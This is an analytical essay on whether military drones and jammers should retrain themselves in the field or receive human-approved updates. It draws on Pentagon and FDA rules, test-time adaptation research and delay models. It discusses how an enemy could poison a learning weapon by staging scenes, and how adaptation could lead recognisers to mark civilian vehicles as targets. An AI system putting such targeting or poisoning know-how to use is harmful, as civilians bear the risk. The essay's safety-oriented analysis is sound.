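The Pentagon's instruction on Accelerated Mission Software encourages programmers to use AI without reducing the testing required. Harper reports that AI-written code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code, and that a human must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and important datasets they used. If the software itself contains AI, officials must confirm before deployment that it meets its performance benchmarks and keep checking them during use.

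These rules suit supervised updates well. Continuous checking would shorten the first stage of an update, noticing that the software is failing, and the records would help engineers trace a fault or undo a change. It is less clear how the approval rule applies to a weapon that retrains itself, because new parameters are not code in the ordinary sense and officials evidently had programming assistants in mind. But if a person must approve a few lines that an AI has written for a weapon's safety functions, it would be odd to let a recogniser rewrite itself without approval.

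The Pentagon's test office also issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, so testers have some guidance, though their methods may not be good enough. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They studied AI agents that help commanders, pursue goals over many steps and keep a memory, and excluded ordinary recognisers. They conclude that tests of such agents can meet every procedural requirement and still not justify confidence in how the system will behave in service.

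Part of the reason is that an agent with a memory changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. A weapon that learns on board has the same problem. The paper recommends narrower claims about what a system can do, release in stages, and test evidence with an expiry date. An expiry date would also suit test evidence for a recogniser, because its last test becomes a less reliable guide to its accuracy each time the enemy changes camouflage.

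### Approving changes in advance

Review can take longer than testing, and an approved envelope is meant to shorten the review. Officials decide beforehand which changes people may make and what tests each new version must pass. Any change within those limits can then go ahead without another full review. The Australian proposal for deployable retraining teams depends on an arrangement like this.

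Medicine has the most developed example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a medical device, which is awkward for makers of AI that reads scans and improves with more data. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another review.

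In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of devices that use AI for a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker expects to make. The second sets out how the maker will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each new version, including the results a version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. The maker does not release a version that fails its tests, and the device has to stay within its intended use.

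For example, a company might sell software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays from two makes of scanner. Its plan could allow the company to add a third make after retraining, as long as the new version finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a separate set of images. The plan would not allow the company to make the software look for tumours as well.

An envelope for the imaginary drone could follow the same outline. A unit could retrain the recogniser to find the same types of vehicle under new coverings, but could not add pickup trucks to the list or change what the drone does when it loses its link. Each version would have to recognise a set share of netted tanks without making more mistakes on a library of civilian vehicles. A named officer would approve the release, and the unit would keep the old version. Much of this would fit within DoDD 3000.09, which already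 lets the amount of retesting depend on the change.

The medical model, however, depends on the maker being able to predict what will change. Unlike the manufacturer of a hospital's new scanner, an enemy is trying to defeat the software and may choose a disguise because the envelope does not cover it. Officials can reduce this problem by approving a class of change, such as any covering on a known vehicle, instead of a list of patterns. But the wider the class, the less they can infer from the original tests about the next example in it.

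Correct answers are also harder to get in war. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with another scan or an operation, while a unit may never learn whether the shape under the netting was a tank or a decoy. The enemy may even have placed it there to mislead whoever collects the training data. The FDA has no urgent need for the devices it reviews, but a commander who both needs an update and approves it has a reason to accept a weak test. Fixed pass marks, set by someone outside the unit, would carry over from medicine quite well and help counter that temptation.

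Of the FDA's safeguards, falling back on the existing version transfers least well to weapons. By law, the FDA can authorise a plan for changing a device only if the device is safe and effective without the changes, so a hospital loses little when an update fails its test. A drone unit has no such fallback if its recogniser no longer works against the enemy's vehicles, and each day it waits for an update leaves it at a disadvantage.

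An envelope can allow on-board learning. The FDA's guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people make, and a military authority could in principle write an envelope for either. The envelope limits what may change, but whether a person must approve each version is a separate decision.

### What fast updates depend on

Advocates of on-board learning can fairly reply that the impressive update times were achieved under favourable conditions. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* supports their premise, finding that new threats require much faster updates than the Air Force's reprogramming system was designed to deliver. It also examines the technologies that would let aircraft reprogram themselves in flight.

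Fast updates need good links between the front and the engineers, which an enemy will attack with jammers, missiles and computer intrusions. Breaking Defense points out that the Air Force's three-hour cycle relies on high-bandwidth connections to a central hub. Jamming affects a team near the front less because it needs a much shorter link, perhaps only a cable to a drone that has landed, but no supervised update can reach a weapon that is cut off altogether.

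Secrecy can block data even when the link works. Colonel Gary Brock of Army Cyber Command complained in 2024 of the "inordinate amount of time" people spend moving data between systems with different classification levels. Clearer rules about what has to be secret would help, as would common formats. The U.S. Army's *Radio Frequency Data Pilot shaping Army warfighting operations in the electromagnetic spectrum* describes an effort to standardise signal data so that operators can load the same technique on different equipment with little extra work.

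The shortage of data is a weaker argument for on-board learning than it seems, because a weapon working alone has even less data than a central hub. Koslov said in 2024 that jammers able to work out their own responses were still a few years away, and that for the time being it was better to send signals to Eglin, where the most people could work on them. A single pod may not encounter an unfamiliar signal often enough to analyse it, but a hub can combine recordings from many aircraft. Processors have improved since 2024, but that does not give a pod more examples of the signal.

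The need for engineers near the front limits how fast supervised updates can become. Ukraine is fighting on its own territory with its drone industry close by, while American forces in the Pacific might be thousands of kilometres from the people who built their weapons. A retraining team needs computers, power, test images and several skilled people, whom the enemy would try to kill. An army could train such teams in peacetime, but it could not give every platoon one.

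Even a skilled team can do little without access to the software. Trevithick reports that the Navy attributes much of the speed of Angry Kitten's updates to government programmers being able to change the code themselves. They can respond to a new radar tactic in days, instead of the months they might otherwise wait for the manufacturer and a revised contract. To retrain a recogniser, a team would need the model's parameters, the training program, the original data or a good part of it, and the legal right to load a new version. If an army doesn't buy these in peacetime, the manufacturer may be the only one able to retrain its weapons. On-board learning would avoid the wait, but the army would have to buy that ability in advance too.

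The most serious reply is that hurried testing may be too limited to show that an update works. Suppose a front-line team has 30 pictures of vehicles under the new netting, trains on 20 and tests on ten. Even if the recogniser gets all ten right, the team can be 95 percent confident only that the recogniser's true accuracy on such pictures is above about 74 percent, so it would be wrong to report that it had shown the fix to work.

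The team can still run its regression suite of old pictures, which matters more for safety than checking whether the fix works. A fix that doesn't work leaves the unit no worse at finding netted tanks than before, but one that makes the recogniser mark civilian trucks as targets could kill people. The suite will not catch every such error. A recogniser that has learned to treat anything under a net as a tank will pass unless the suite includes pictures of farm machinery under tarpaulins.

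## What can on-board learning do that an update cannot?

On-board learning can respond to a change while a weapon is out of contact and still on its mission, which no supervised update can do. It is much less certain that the response will be an improvement. In laboratory tests, models that adjusted themselves without labelled examples have recovered large losses of accuracy, but the same methods have also made working models worse. Premise 4, that on-board learning closes the gap, is most plausible where a weapon soon gets feedback on whether its last output was right. Jammers and navigation systems often get this feedback, but target recognisers seldom do. This lack of feedback also counts against premise 5, that errors from learning do less harm than delay.

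### Learning out of contact

Suppose an underwater drone is an hour into a ten-hour search for mines when it reaches a kind of seabed that its recogniser handles badly. The US Navy can load a better recogniser once the drone surfaces, but can't send one by radio before then because radio hardly penetrates seawater. Sound travels further through water but carries data slowly. At 5,000 bits per second, a modest recogniser of 20 megabytes would take about nine hours to arrive. A drone that could adjust to the new seabed in minutes would work properly for most of the search.

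How much that matters depends on what the drone has to do underwater. If it only makes recordings, sailors can go through them later with a better recogniser and lose little. Learning during the dive is more useful if the drone must act on what it finds, for example by choosing which objects to inspect up close.

A jammer on an aircraft has far less time, because a missile may arrive within minutes of an unfamiliar radar starting to track the aircraft. Even the three-hour update that the US Air Force aims for would be too late. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures to let jammers work out responses to unknown radars in flight. Adaptive jamming is probably the closest that on-board learning has come to combat use, although in 2024 the head of the Air Force's spectrum warfare wing still thought such jammers were a few years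 away. Manufacturers rarely disclose whether a jammer learns or chooses from a library of techniques that engineers loaded beforehand.

Jamming suits on-board learning because the jammer can observe how the radar reacts. A radar that loses its target usually goes back to searching, which changes its signal. The jammer can detect that change, so it can try a technique, check the result and try another. A radar crew could fake the reaction, but the jammer still gets better feedback than most weapons do.

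Short missions make learning on board both more necessary and less useful. An attack drone with a 20-minute flight cannot wait for an update, but it may pass only a few vehicles under netting to learn from, and it destroys whatever it has learned when it explodes. The next drone starts from the old model unless the first one transmitted its changes. If the first drone had a link good enough for that, it could probably have sent its pictures to people instead.

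### How a model can change without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during use, based on incoming data that people have not labelled. The mildest kind does not change the trained weights. Many image networks, for example, rescale their internal values using averages recorded during training. If smoke makes every picture greyer, those averages no longer fit, and the software can recalculate them from the latest batch of pictures.

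Tent, a widely used method from 2021, also adjusts a small set of parameters to make the model's answers more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Suppose the imaginary drone's recogniser gives a netted tank a 60 percent chance of being a T-90 and a 40 percent chance of being a Leopard 2. The entropy is 0.97 bits. If Tent's adjustments move the split to 95 and 5, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. This helps if the tank is a T-90, but if it is a Leopard 2, the recogniser is now more confident in a wrong answer. Tent relies on the model already being right most of the time, so that the extra confidence mostly reinforces correct answers.

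A model can also learn with its parameters frozen, by storing new cases in a memory and using them in its answers when similar cases turn up. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sorts adaptation methods by whether they change the input, some of the parameters, small added modules, most or all of the network, or an external memory. Changing the whole network can correct the widest range of errors but can also do the most damage. A memory leaves the network intact but can fill up with wrong or outdated entries.

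The survey recommends the smallest change that can handle the expected shift, and warns against large, lasting changes when feedback is weak or there is no good way to undo them. Both conditions are common for a weapon operating on its own, so the advice favours small, temporary adjustments. This would rule out most of what advocates mean by a weapon that keeps improving in the field.

DARPA and the US Army have funded research in this area, including *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), a dataset for detecting errors and adapting models during use.

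### When adaptation helps and when it does harm

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three test-time adaptation methods on small pictures of animals and vehicles that had been blurred, fogged or otherwise degraded in 15 ways, each at five strengths. Tent did best, raising average accuracy by 13.3 points to just under 87 percent. On the hardest pictures, those with severe random noise, it raised accuracy from 27 to 67 percent. Tent did worse than the frozen model in six of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods did worse in seven. These losses were small (one was 1.1 points) and occurred where the frozen model was already at least 90 percent accurate. None of the methods collapsed over a run of 256 batches without a reset.

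These are good results for advocates, but the run did not test what happens when one kind of object dominates the stream for a while. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger collection of damaged pictures. Tent gained 14.7 points when the classes arrived well mixed. When successive pictures were strongly related, it lost 12.7 points and did not help with any of the 15 kinds of damage.

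A drone's camera produces the second kind of stream. It may film one column of lorries for a minute and then an empty field. By Zhou and colleagues' formula, a batch of B related pictures can be worth as little as B/C independent ones. Here C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ), and ϱ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the dependence between successive inputs fades. If ϱ is 0.81, C is 37, and 200 video frames may be worth only about five independent pictures.

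Learning also slows sharply when the stand-in for correct answers, such as confidence, gives poor guidance. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a learner recovered from a shift in 19 steps, but needed 322 when the guidance was a quarter as strong. If the guidance is misleading enough, their theory does not guarantee recovery, however long the learner runs.

*ZeroSiam* (2025) describes how a model can become more confident without learning anything useful, by inflating its scores or drifting towards giving every input the same answer. The risk is greater for weaker models because their first answers are less reliable. This is a problem in the netting example, where the recogniser needs to adapt because it has lost much of its accuracy, but that same loss makes adaptation more likely to go wrong.

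*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) lists safeguards that reset the model to its original version at fixed intervals, restore some of its weights, or check whether it has moved too far from its original statistics. A reset limits the damage when the model learns something wrong, but it also erases anything useful the model has learned. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains that occasional labels from a person can also keep the model stable. However, a drone that can receive labels has a working link, and people could use that link to send an update.

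Adaptation takes computing time as well. *Tempora* (2026) compares methods under time limits. Under a 200-millisecond limit, the most accurate method, at 70 percent, was available only about a sixth of the time, which cut its useful accuracy to under 12 percent. A simpler method met the limit and kept its full accuracy of 59 percent.

### Can a weapon tell whether it is improving?

A weapon could switch off adaptation if it could detect when adapting was doing harm. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) proves that the incoming data may not contain enough information to detect this. The paper uses a simple classifier that gives each object one score and separates two equally common classes with a threshold at zero. Scores for one class centre on +μ and for the other on −μ, both with spread σ. If new conditions add the same amount δ to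 every score, the classifier can compensate by moving its threshold to the average of the last n scores.

That average is only an estimate, so the frozen threshold does better for small shifts. Adaptation starts to help when the size of δ exceeds roughly √(μ² + σ²)/√n. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, this is about 0.5 for 20 objects and 0.16 for 200. A weapon that has seen only a few vehicles should therefore not adjust its threshold for small shifts.

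The average score can also move because the mix of objects has changed. Suppose high scores indicate military vehicles, and the drone turns onto a road where nine in ten vehicles are civilian. The vehicles look the same as before, but the average score falls to −1.6, and the adaptive classifier moves its threshold there. It then marks about 34 percent of the civilian vehicles as military, compared with 2 percent for the frozen classifier. Software that uses only the average could not distinguish this from a real shift in the scores, where moving the threshold would be correct.

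A selector, which decides whether and how a model adapts, can choose better with more detailed evidence. Jhawar and Wang ran 36 pairs of trials, with the same pictures arriving in a different order within each pair. The options were four adaptation methods and no adaptation, and the best one changed with the order in 33 pairs. A selector that used 11 measurements of how the model's outputs varied over time chose the best option in 93 percent of trials, compared with 46 percent for one that ignored order. In a separate experiment with randomised streams, tracking the order gave no such advantage. A selector therefore has to suit the conditions it will meet, which in war depend partly on the enemy.

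US Navy researchers had met a similar problem in 2023. Goodman and colleagues wanted to use learning software for automatic tracking on aircraft carrier decks, and proposed an architecture to monitor, adapt and certify it. A monitor would compare the system with its requirements and use stored test examples to check whether it had forgotten what it had learned. It would then alert users, start retraining or shut the system down. The monitor had no correct answers for live data, so it could not measure accuracy there, and the team used confidence and related measures instead.

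In the trials on rotated digits, retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The published rates of change for the two trials overlap, so it is hard to say at what rate retraining stops helping. The team deferred work on certification, which a weapon would need before anyone could field it.

### A robot that adds to its own memory

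A more recent system comes closer to what advocates want. Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, describe robots that keep learning after they leave the laboratory. Six of the ten authors work for Skylark Labs, which builds the system; the others are at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

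The robot has frozen components that perceive the scene, plan the task and control movement. It also has a memory of short records, each storing a movement and the situation in which it worked. To grasp a box in a new position, the robot finds the nearest record and shifts the stored movement to fit. If the situation is close to the limit of what that record covers, and on-board sensors confirm that the grasp succeeded, the robot saves the new movement as another record without a person labeling or approving it.

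The researchers tested the system on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a quadrotor and an off-road vehicle. They varied the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects' positions, and sometimes hid part of an object. After the robots had worked through these variations and added to their memories, the average success rate for individual skills rose from 74.0 to 87.9 percent.

Average success on complete tasks improved much less, from 65.8 to 68.0 percent across the same five platforms. Singh and colleagues treat the two results as separate measurements, so the results do not contradict each other, but a commander would care more about success on complete tasks. The descriptions of the 87.9 percent result conflict. In one place it comes from a separate test set, and in another from the stream of variations on which the robots had been learning. A score on that stream would be weaker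 evidence of how the robots handle conditions they have not yet met.

The memory protected earlier skills in simulation. As the system learned in five environments in turn, its performance in the earlier ones fell by an average of 0.5 points. With LoRA, a standard method that trains a small number of added parameters, performance fell by 11.4 points. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on the physical robots.

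Most of the system's other limits are directly relevant to weapons. It extends existing skills to slightly unfamiliar cases, such as a heavier load or thicker vegetation, but does not attempt anything wholly new. Some of the test tasks were military, including a sweep for explosive devices, but no enemy was trying to defeat the robots. None of the tests involved choosing a target to attack, and Singh and colleagues state that their results do not imply autonomous weapon selection or engagement. They also acknowledge that a wrong record can stay in memory and be reused, and they have not measured how often the robot saves one.

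### The feedback problem

The robot can check a grasp because its fingers register contact and force. A drone has no comparable sensor to confirm that the vehicle it identified was a tank. It can measure whether it flew steadily and kept the vehicle in view, but those readings would be the same if the vehicle were a tractor.

A machine that works among cooperative people can learn by asking them questions. The main example in *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) is a hotel robot that meets an unfamiliar guest, asks for the guest's name and uses the answer to label the pictures it takes. A drone cannot get a correct label this way for a vehicle covered in netting, because the crew will not identify it.

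The result of an attack is not a much better label. A one-way drone is destroyed before it can record what it hit. If a drone survives, its camera shows smoke and wreckage, which look similar whether it hit a tank, a decoy or a farm machine. A hit also confirms only that the weapon reached its aim point, not that the target was the right one.

Without correct labels from an outside source, the recogniser has to treat its own confident guesses as correct. Suppose the drone flies over 100 objects under nets and the recogniser labels them all as tanks, but 40 are farm machines. Training on those labels will make it more confident that netted farm machines are tanks. If it instead labels every netted object as harmless, the drone may never fly close enough to find the tanks it missed. In both cases, the recogniser's errors affect what it learns next. An enemy who knew that the drone was learning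 could deliberately arrange such scenes to poison its training, since, as *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) points out, adaptation treats the data it receives as trustworthy.

Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on what the software does. A jammer that learns the wrong response may leave its aircraft no better protected than before, although a bad signal can also reveal the aircraft. The risk falls mainly on the aircraft's crew. A target recogniser that learns something wrong may identify things as targets that it previously would not have, and civilians bear much of that risk.

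Small changes in error rates can matter a lot because civilian vehicles usually outnumber military ones. Suppose 100 netted tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles pass beneath the drone. If adaptation lets it find ten more of the tanks but also makes it mislabel an extra 1 percent of the civilian vehicles, it adds ten false targets along with the ten real ones. To accept premise 5 for a recogniser, officials would need a reliable estimate, before the learning took place, of how much more often it would mislabel civilian vehicles, and none of these studies provides one for a weapon.

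### Forgetting and fleets that drift apart

Learning something correct can also do harm. The parameters that help a neural network recognise netted tanks also help it recognise other vehicles, so changing them for the netting may make it worse at recognising those vehicles. Liu and colleagues call this loss of earlier abilities when learning a new task catastrophic forgetting. In the simulated robot trials, success fell by more than five points on 34.7 percent of earlier tasks after LoRA had adapted to new environments, compared with 2.1 percent for the robot's memory.

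An external memory leaves the old weights unchanged, but it can still change how the drone labels objects. If the drone records a tarpaulin-covered tractor as a tank, that record may override a frozen recogniser that would have labelled the next tractor correctly. The memory also has limited space, so the software must merge or delete records, and it may lose a rare but important case because the drone hasn't used it for a while.

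A drone could carry a set of labelled test pictures and check each new version of its model against them, much as the Navy architecture does. This would catch some cases where the drone had forgotten old skills. It would not show whether the drone had learned the new netting correctly, because no labelled pictures of that netting existed before take-off.

If 200 drones each revise their recognisers every ten minutes, they produce 1,200 versions in an hour. A drone that spent the morning over woodland may learn to treat netting as evidence of a tank, while one that spent it over farms may learn to treat it as evidence against one. If the two disagree about the same vehicle, their operator has no test results to show which is more reliable.

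Richard and colleagues describe related problems in command systems made up of several AI agents. Outputs that are acceptable on their own may conflict when combined, and some behaviour appears only in the whole system, which makes it hard to trace to any one part.

The drones could share what they learn to stay consistent, but then one drone's mistake could spread to all of them. Alternatively, a unit could collect the different versions after the drones land, test them and load the best one on every drone. That would also keep the drones consistent, and it would make the process a supervised update, since people would choose and approve the version.

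### Which countermeasures could learning overcome?

To overcome a countermeasure by learning, a weapon needs sensors that still receive information separating the right answer from the wrong one, hardware that can act on that information, and some indication of which changes are improvements. Many of the countermeasures in Ukraine leave the weapon without at least one of these.

| Change facing the weapon | What learning would need | Prospects |
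|---|---|---|
| Noise or blur across the whole picture | A varied stream of pictures | Good in laboratory tests |
| A familiar signal that has shifted slightly | A receiver that covers the new signal | Plausible, especially if the sender reacts |
| New paint or netting on a known vehicle | Visible features that still separate the types, and mostly correct guesses | Uncertain |
| Realistic decoys | A cue that the decoy lacks, and some way to confirm it | Poor for a weapon on its own |
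| Loss of satellite navigation | Another source of position, such as a camera | Possible only if the weapon carries one |
| An enemy drone on a fibre-optic line | A radio signal for the jammer to disrupt | None |
| A transmission outside the equipment's frequency band | Different hardware | None |

Paint and netting are the difficult cases. The laboratory gains were mostly on images damaged all over. Guha Majumdar and Saha found improvements of 26 to 28 points for noise but only about five for weather effects such as fog and snow. Netting changes how the vehicle looks but not the road and trees around it, so recalculating averages over the whole picture will probably help less. Even with correct labels, the TNO researchers recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy, so a drone that has to guess the labels in flight will probably recover less.

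The countermeasures that change fastest are not always the easiest to overcome by learning. A jammer could learn to follow a drone's changes of frequency, for example, but only across the frequencies the jammer's amplifier covers. Evidence that enemies adapt quickly therefore supports on-board learning only where software alone can counter the change.

### Learning to navigate but not to choose targets

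A compromise is to let a weapon learn how to navigate and follow objects while the rules and models that identify targets stay fixed. Engineers could set approved limits on what the weapon may learn. A drone might learn how its motors respond in cold air, how the wind is pushing it, or how a vehicle tends to move along a rough track, but nothing it learned could change which objects it counted as military vehicles.

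Feedback is much better for these functions. A tracker predicts where a vehicle will be in the next frame, and a fraction of a second later the camera shows where it is. A navigation system predicts its position and can check that against the next landmark it recognises. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes robots that learn similarly, by predicting an action's effect and comparing the prediction with what happens. The Skylark robots also learned movement and handling, so their results support this compromise more than a recogniser that retrains itself.

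The compromise would leave the netting problem to supervised updates, but it would help with jamming, which is the better-documented threat and the one most likely to prevent an update from arriving.

Changes to steering can also affect targeting. If the tracker and the recogniser share part of a neural network, a change to one can alter the other, so engineers would have to keep the models separate and confirm that the recogniser's outputs were identical before and after each flight. Even then, the tracker determines which part of the image the recogniser processes. If an operator approves an attack on a tank and the tracker shifts to the lorry beside it, the drone will hit the lorry even though its target rules have not changed.

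## How much is a shorter delay worth?

In a simple model with invented numbers, cutting the update delay from several months to a week can triple a weapon's success rate, while cutting it from a week to a few hours usually adds little. The second cut helps much more if the enemy changes every few days or saves a new countermeasure for a decisive battle. The model illustrates how delay affects success but does not predict how any real weapon would perform. The results support premise 3, that the loss of performance decides engagements, much more strongly for long delays than for short ones.

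### A formula for delay

Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every T days, and a working fix reaches the weapon D days after each change. When the weapon's software matches what the enemy is doing, a share H of its attacks succeed. Between the enemy's change and the fix, only a smaller share L succeed. If D is shorter than T, the weapon spends D/T of its time mismatched, and its average success rate is

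H − (H − L) × D/T

If D is at least as long as T, the enemy has always changed again by the time the fix arrives, so the average is L.

With H = 0.70 and L = 0.20, the formula gives these averages:

| Update delay | Enemy changes every 60 days | Enemy changes every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30 days | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 7 days | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 1 day | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 days (2.4 hours) | 0.70 | 0.69 |

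Sixty days is within the six to 12 weeks that Bronk and Watling estimate for drone forces. At that pace, a force that replaces six-monthly updates with weekly ones gains 44 successes per 100 attacks. Cutting the delay from a week to 2.4 hours adds about six more. For an army making 10,000 attacks a month, that is nearly 600 extra successes, a substantial gain. But the army could get most of them by cutting the delay to one day, with a person still approving each version.

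When the enemy changes every five days, a weekly update always arrives too late. On-board learning then does far better than a weekly update, but only moderately better than a daily one.

The gain also depends on how much the countermeasure lowers the success rate. If an operator watching the video can still recognise most netted tanks, L might be 0.60, and cutting the delay from a week to hours would add only about one success per 100 attacks.

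Real figures for H and L are scarce, but Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, gave some to a House subcommittee. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (Patt, 2024) puts the Excalibur shell's hit rate at 70 percent when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent six weeks later. The assessments in The Washington Post also show a collapse, but a slower one. Patt adds that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones reach about 50 percent "efficiency", while units that depend on companies struggle to reach 20 percent. He credits these examples to Jack Watling of RUSI.

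With the H and L used above, an average of 50 percent would mean the software was out of date 40 percent of the time. The testimony does not define efficiency, and units with their own programmers may also have better pilots. Even so, the comparison is the best public evidence that a shorter delay is worth a lot in combat. The faster units shortened the delay by using their own programmers, so the comparison supports retraining near the front but doesn't test weapons that change themselves.

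### When an on-board change goes wrong

The calculations so far assume that every fix works. Suppose instead that an on-board change takes 2.4 hours but has a probability q of going wrong, which leaves performance at L until the enemy's next change. With 60 days between enemy changes, average performance is about 0.699 − 0.499q. If more than about 11 percent of on-board changes go wrong, this average falls below the weekly update's 0.642, even without counting harm to friendly troops or civilians.

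If supervised updates take D₁ days and on-board changes take D₂, the break-even value is

q = (D₁ − D₂)/(T − D₂)

H and L cancel out, so the break-even rate does not depend on how badly a countermeasure hurts. Against a daily update, the rate is only 1.5 percent, but it rises to 18 percent if the enemy changes every five days. At that pace, on-board learning beats a weekly update whenever it has any chance of working.

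Nobody has published a value of q for a weapon. Mixed laboratory results for test-time adaptation suggest that q could be above or below 11 percent.

Advocates can object that supervised updates go wrong too. If one in 20 did, the break-even rate would rise to about 16 percent. They can also point out that a force could use both methods, letting the weapon adjust itself within hours and replacing what it learned with a tested version a week later. A failed on-board change that left performance at L would be no worse than waiting. Even if failed changes cut the success rate to zero for the week, the combination would beat weekly updates alone unless q exceeded 71 percent.

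This is a good argument for on-board learning as a stopgap, judged by success rates alone. But it applies only to weapons that people can reload after a week, which excludes a one-way drone already in flight. It also leaves out any harm from a failed change other than missed targets.

### Random timing and partial fixes

Operations researchers have built more careful versions of this calculation. Golany, Kress and colleagues (2011) model problems such as insurgents' roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan in *Resource Allocation in an Asymmetric Technology Race with Temporary Advantages*. In their model, a new weapon does a fixed amount of damage per day until the defender can counter it, so total damage is proportional to the delay, as in the formula above.

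They let the development times vary at random, however, with the same chance of success each day regardless of how long the wait has been. If both the enemy's changes and the fixes follow this pattern, the weapon spends D/(D + T) of its time mismatched, where D and T are now averages. Weekly updates against an enemy who changes every five days then give 0.41 instead of 0.20, because some fixes arrive early and some countermeasures last longer than usual. The simple formula therefore understates the value of slow updates and overstates what on-board learning adds, which in this case falls from 0.49 to 0.28.

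A game from computer security gives a similar result. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a version in which an attacker and a defender keep retaking control of a shared resource, each moving at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves every P days and the attacker every T days, with P shorter than T, the attacker controls the resource for P/(2T) of the time. The defender waits P/2 on average before moving, so this share is again D/T. A defender slower than the attacker still has control for T/(2P) of the time. But in the game any move by the defender restores control, and a recogniser retrained on last season's netting may be no help with this season's.

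Shortening the delay also costs money. If doubling the budget halves the expected delay, then in Golany and colleagues' model a threat four times as damaging justifies twice the spending. On the same assumption, cutting the delay from a week to 2.4 hours would cost 70 times as much. On-board learning could be an exception, because once an army has paid to develop it, each further change is nearly free. That makes it attractive to a force facing many small changes.

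Fixes may also be partial. A second paper, *Network Optimization Models for Resource Allocation in Developing Military Countermeasures* (Golany, Kress and colleagues, 2012), adds up the damage over successive periods as stronger fixes replace weaker ones. In the 60-day example, suppose a rough fix raises success from 0.20 to 0.45 within 2.4 hours, and a full update follows on the seventh day. Average success over the 60 days is then 0.67, about halfway between the averages for getting the full fix after a week and getting it within hours.

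The rough fix could be on-board learning, but it could equally be a new tactic the operator thinks of that afternoon. On-board learning in the first week should therefore be compared with a frozen model whose operators are already improvising. If on-board learning is the only fix the weapon will get, it has to recover about 88 percent as much performance as the weekly update would.

### An enemy who speeds up in reply

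The formula treats T as fixed, but an enemy who sees its countermeasures failing sooner may change them more often. The average depends only on the ratio D/T. If a force cuts its delay from 30 days to seven, the enemy can push the average back to 0.45 by changing its countermeasures every 14 days instead of every 60. To hold an on-board learner with a 2.4-hour delay to an average of 0.64, the enemy would have to make an effective change about every 21 hours. Radio operators might manage that for a while, but nobody could repaint a fleet of trucks that often. Advocates can therefore reasonably describe on-board learning as insurance against an enemy who starts changing its countermeasures faster.

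An enemy will not necessarily speed up. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs gains against costs. As the defender invests more, the attacker's optimal effort rises, then falls, and finally drops to zero. An army under attack cannot give up as easily as a criminal hacker, but it can switch countermeasures, for example from jamming to nets or guns. Golany and colleagues also prove that the two-sided race in their model has an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its spending. They take this as a sign that such races may be containable, but admit that real opponents may know too little about each other to reach the equilibrium.

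The enemy can also attack the learning itself. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), another model of cybersecurity, separates an attacker's return on stronger attacks from its return on degrading existing defences. The return on degrading defences is zero when there are none and grows as the defender adds more, so a defender's early advantage can shrink as it invests more. The effect on the final outcome depends on both sides' costs. On-board learning creates this kind of opening because the enemy can poison what the weapon learns.

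Relative speed also affects how the enemy plans. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. They look for whatever fools the current version if the classifier changes slowly, but for whatever will still work after it has reacted if it changes quickly. Ride-hailing drivers have planned for such a reaction by logging off together until the pricing software raised fares, then logging back on.

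Reacting faster than the other side can still help. Zrnic and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, a standard classifier, both the classifier's owner and the people being classified do better when the owner reacts quickly. War is closer to a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a contest, a side that moves second, knowing what the other has done, should do at least as well as if it had moved first.

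But in Zrnic and colleagues' model, the classifier's owner learns from correctly labelled data, which a target recogniser in flight seldom has. Without correct labels, a drone that adapts quickly may only learn sooner whatever the enemy has staged for it. Analysts preparing a supervised update would have some chance of noticing the deception.

### When the first hours matter most

An average over 60 days gives every day equal weight, but battles are not spread evenly. Suppose half of the attacks that matter in each interval take place on the first day, because the enemy switches on a new jammer as its offensive begins, and the rest are spread over the other 59 days. The success rate is then 0.42 with a weekly update, only 0.45 with a daily update, and 0.68 with a fix within 2.4 hours. In this case, on-board learning produces 25 more successes per 100 attacks than a weekly update, and it remains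 better until more than half of its changes go wrong.

An enemy has good reason to time its countermeasures this way. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a country deciding when to exploit a secret weakness in an opponent's computers, given that using it now may prevent using it later. The choice depends partly on the current stakes, and also on the weakness's stealth and persistence. The University of Michigan's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* explains that stealth is the chance that the weakness stays undiscovered after someone exploits it, and persistence is the chance that it stays undiscovered if nobody does. A country should use a less persistent weakness sooner, before the opponent happens to fix it.

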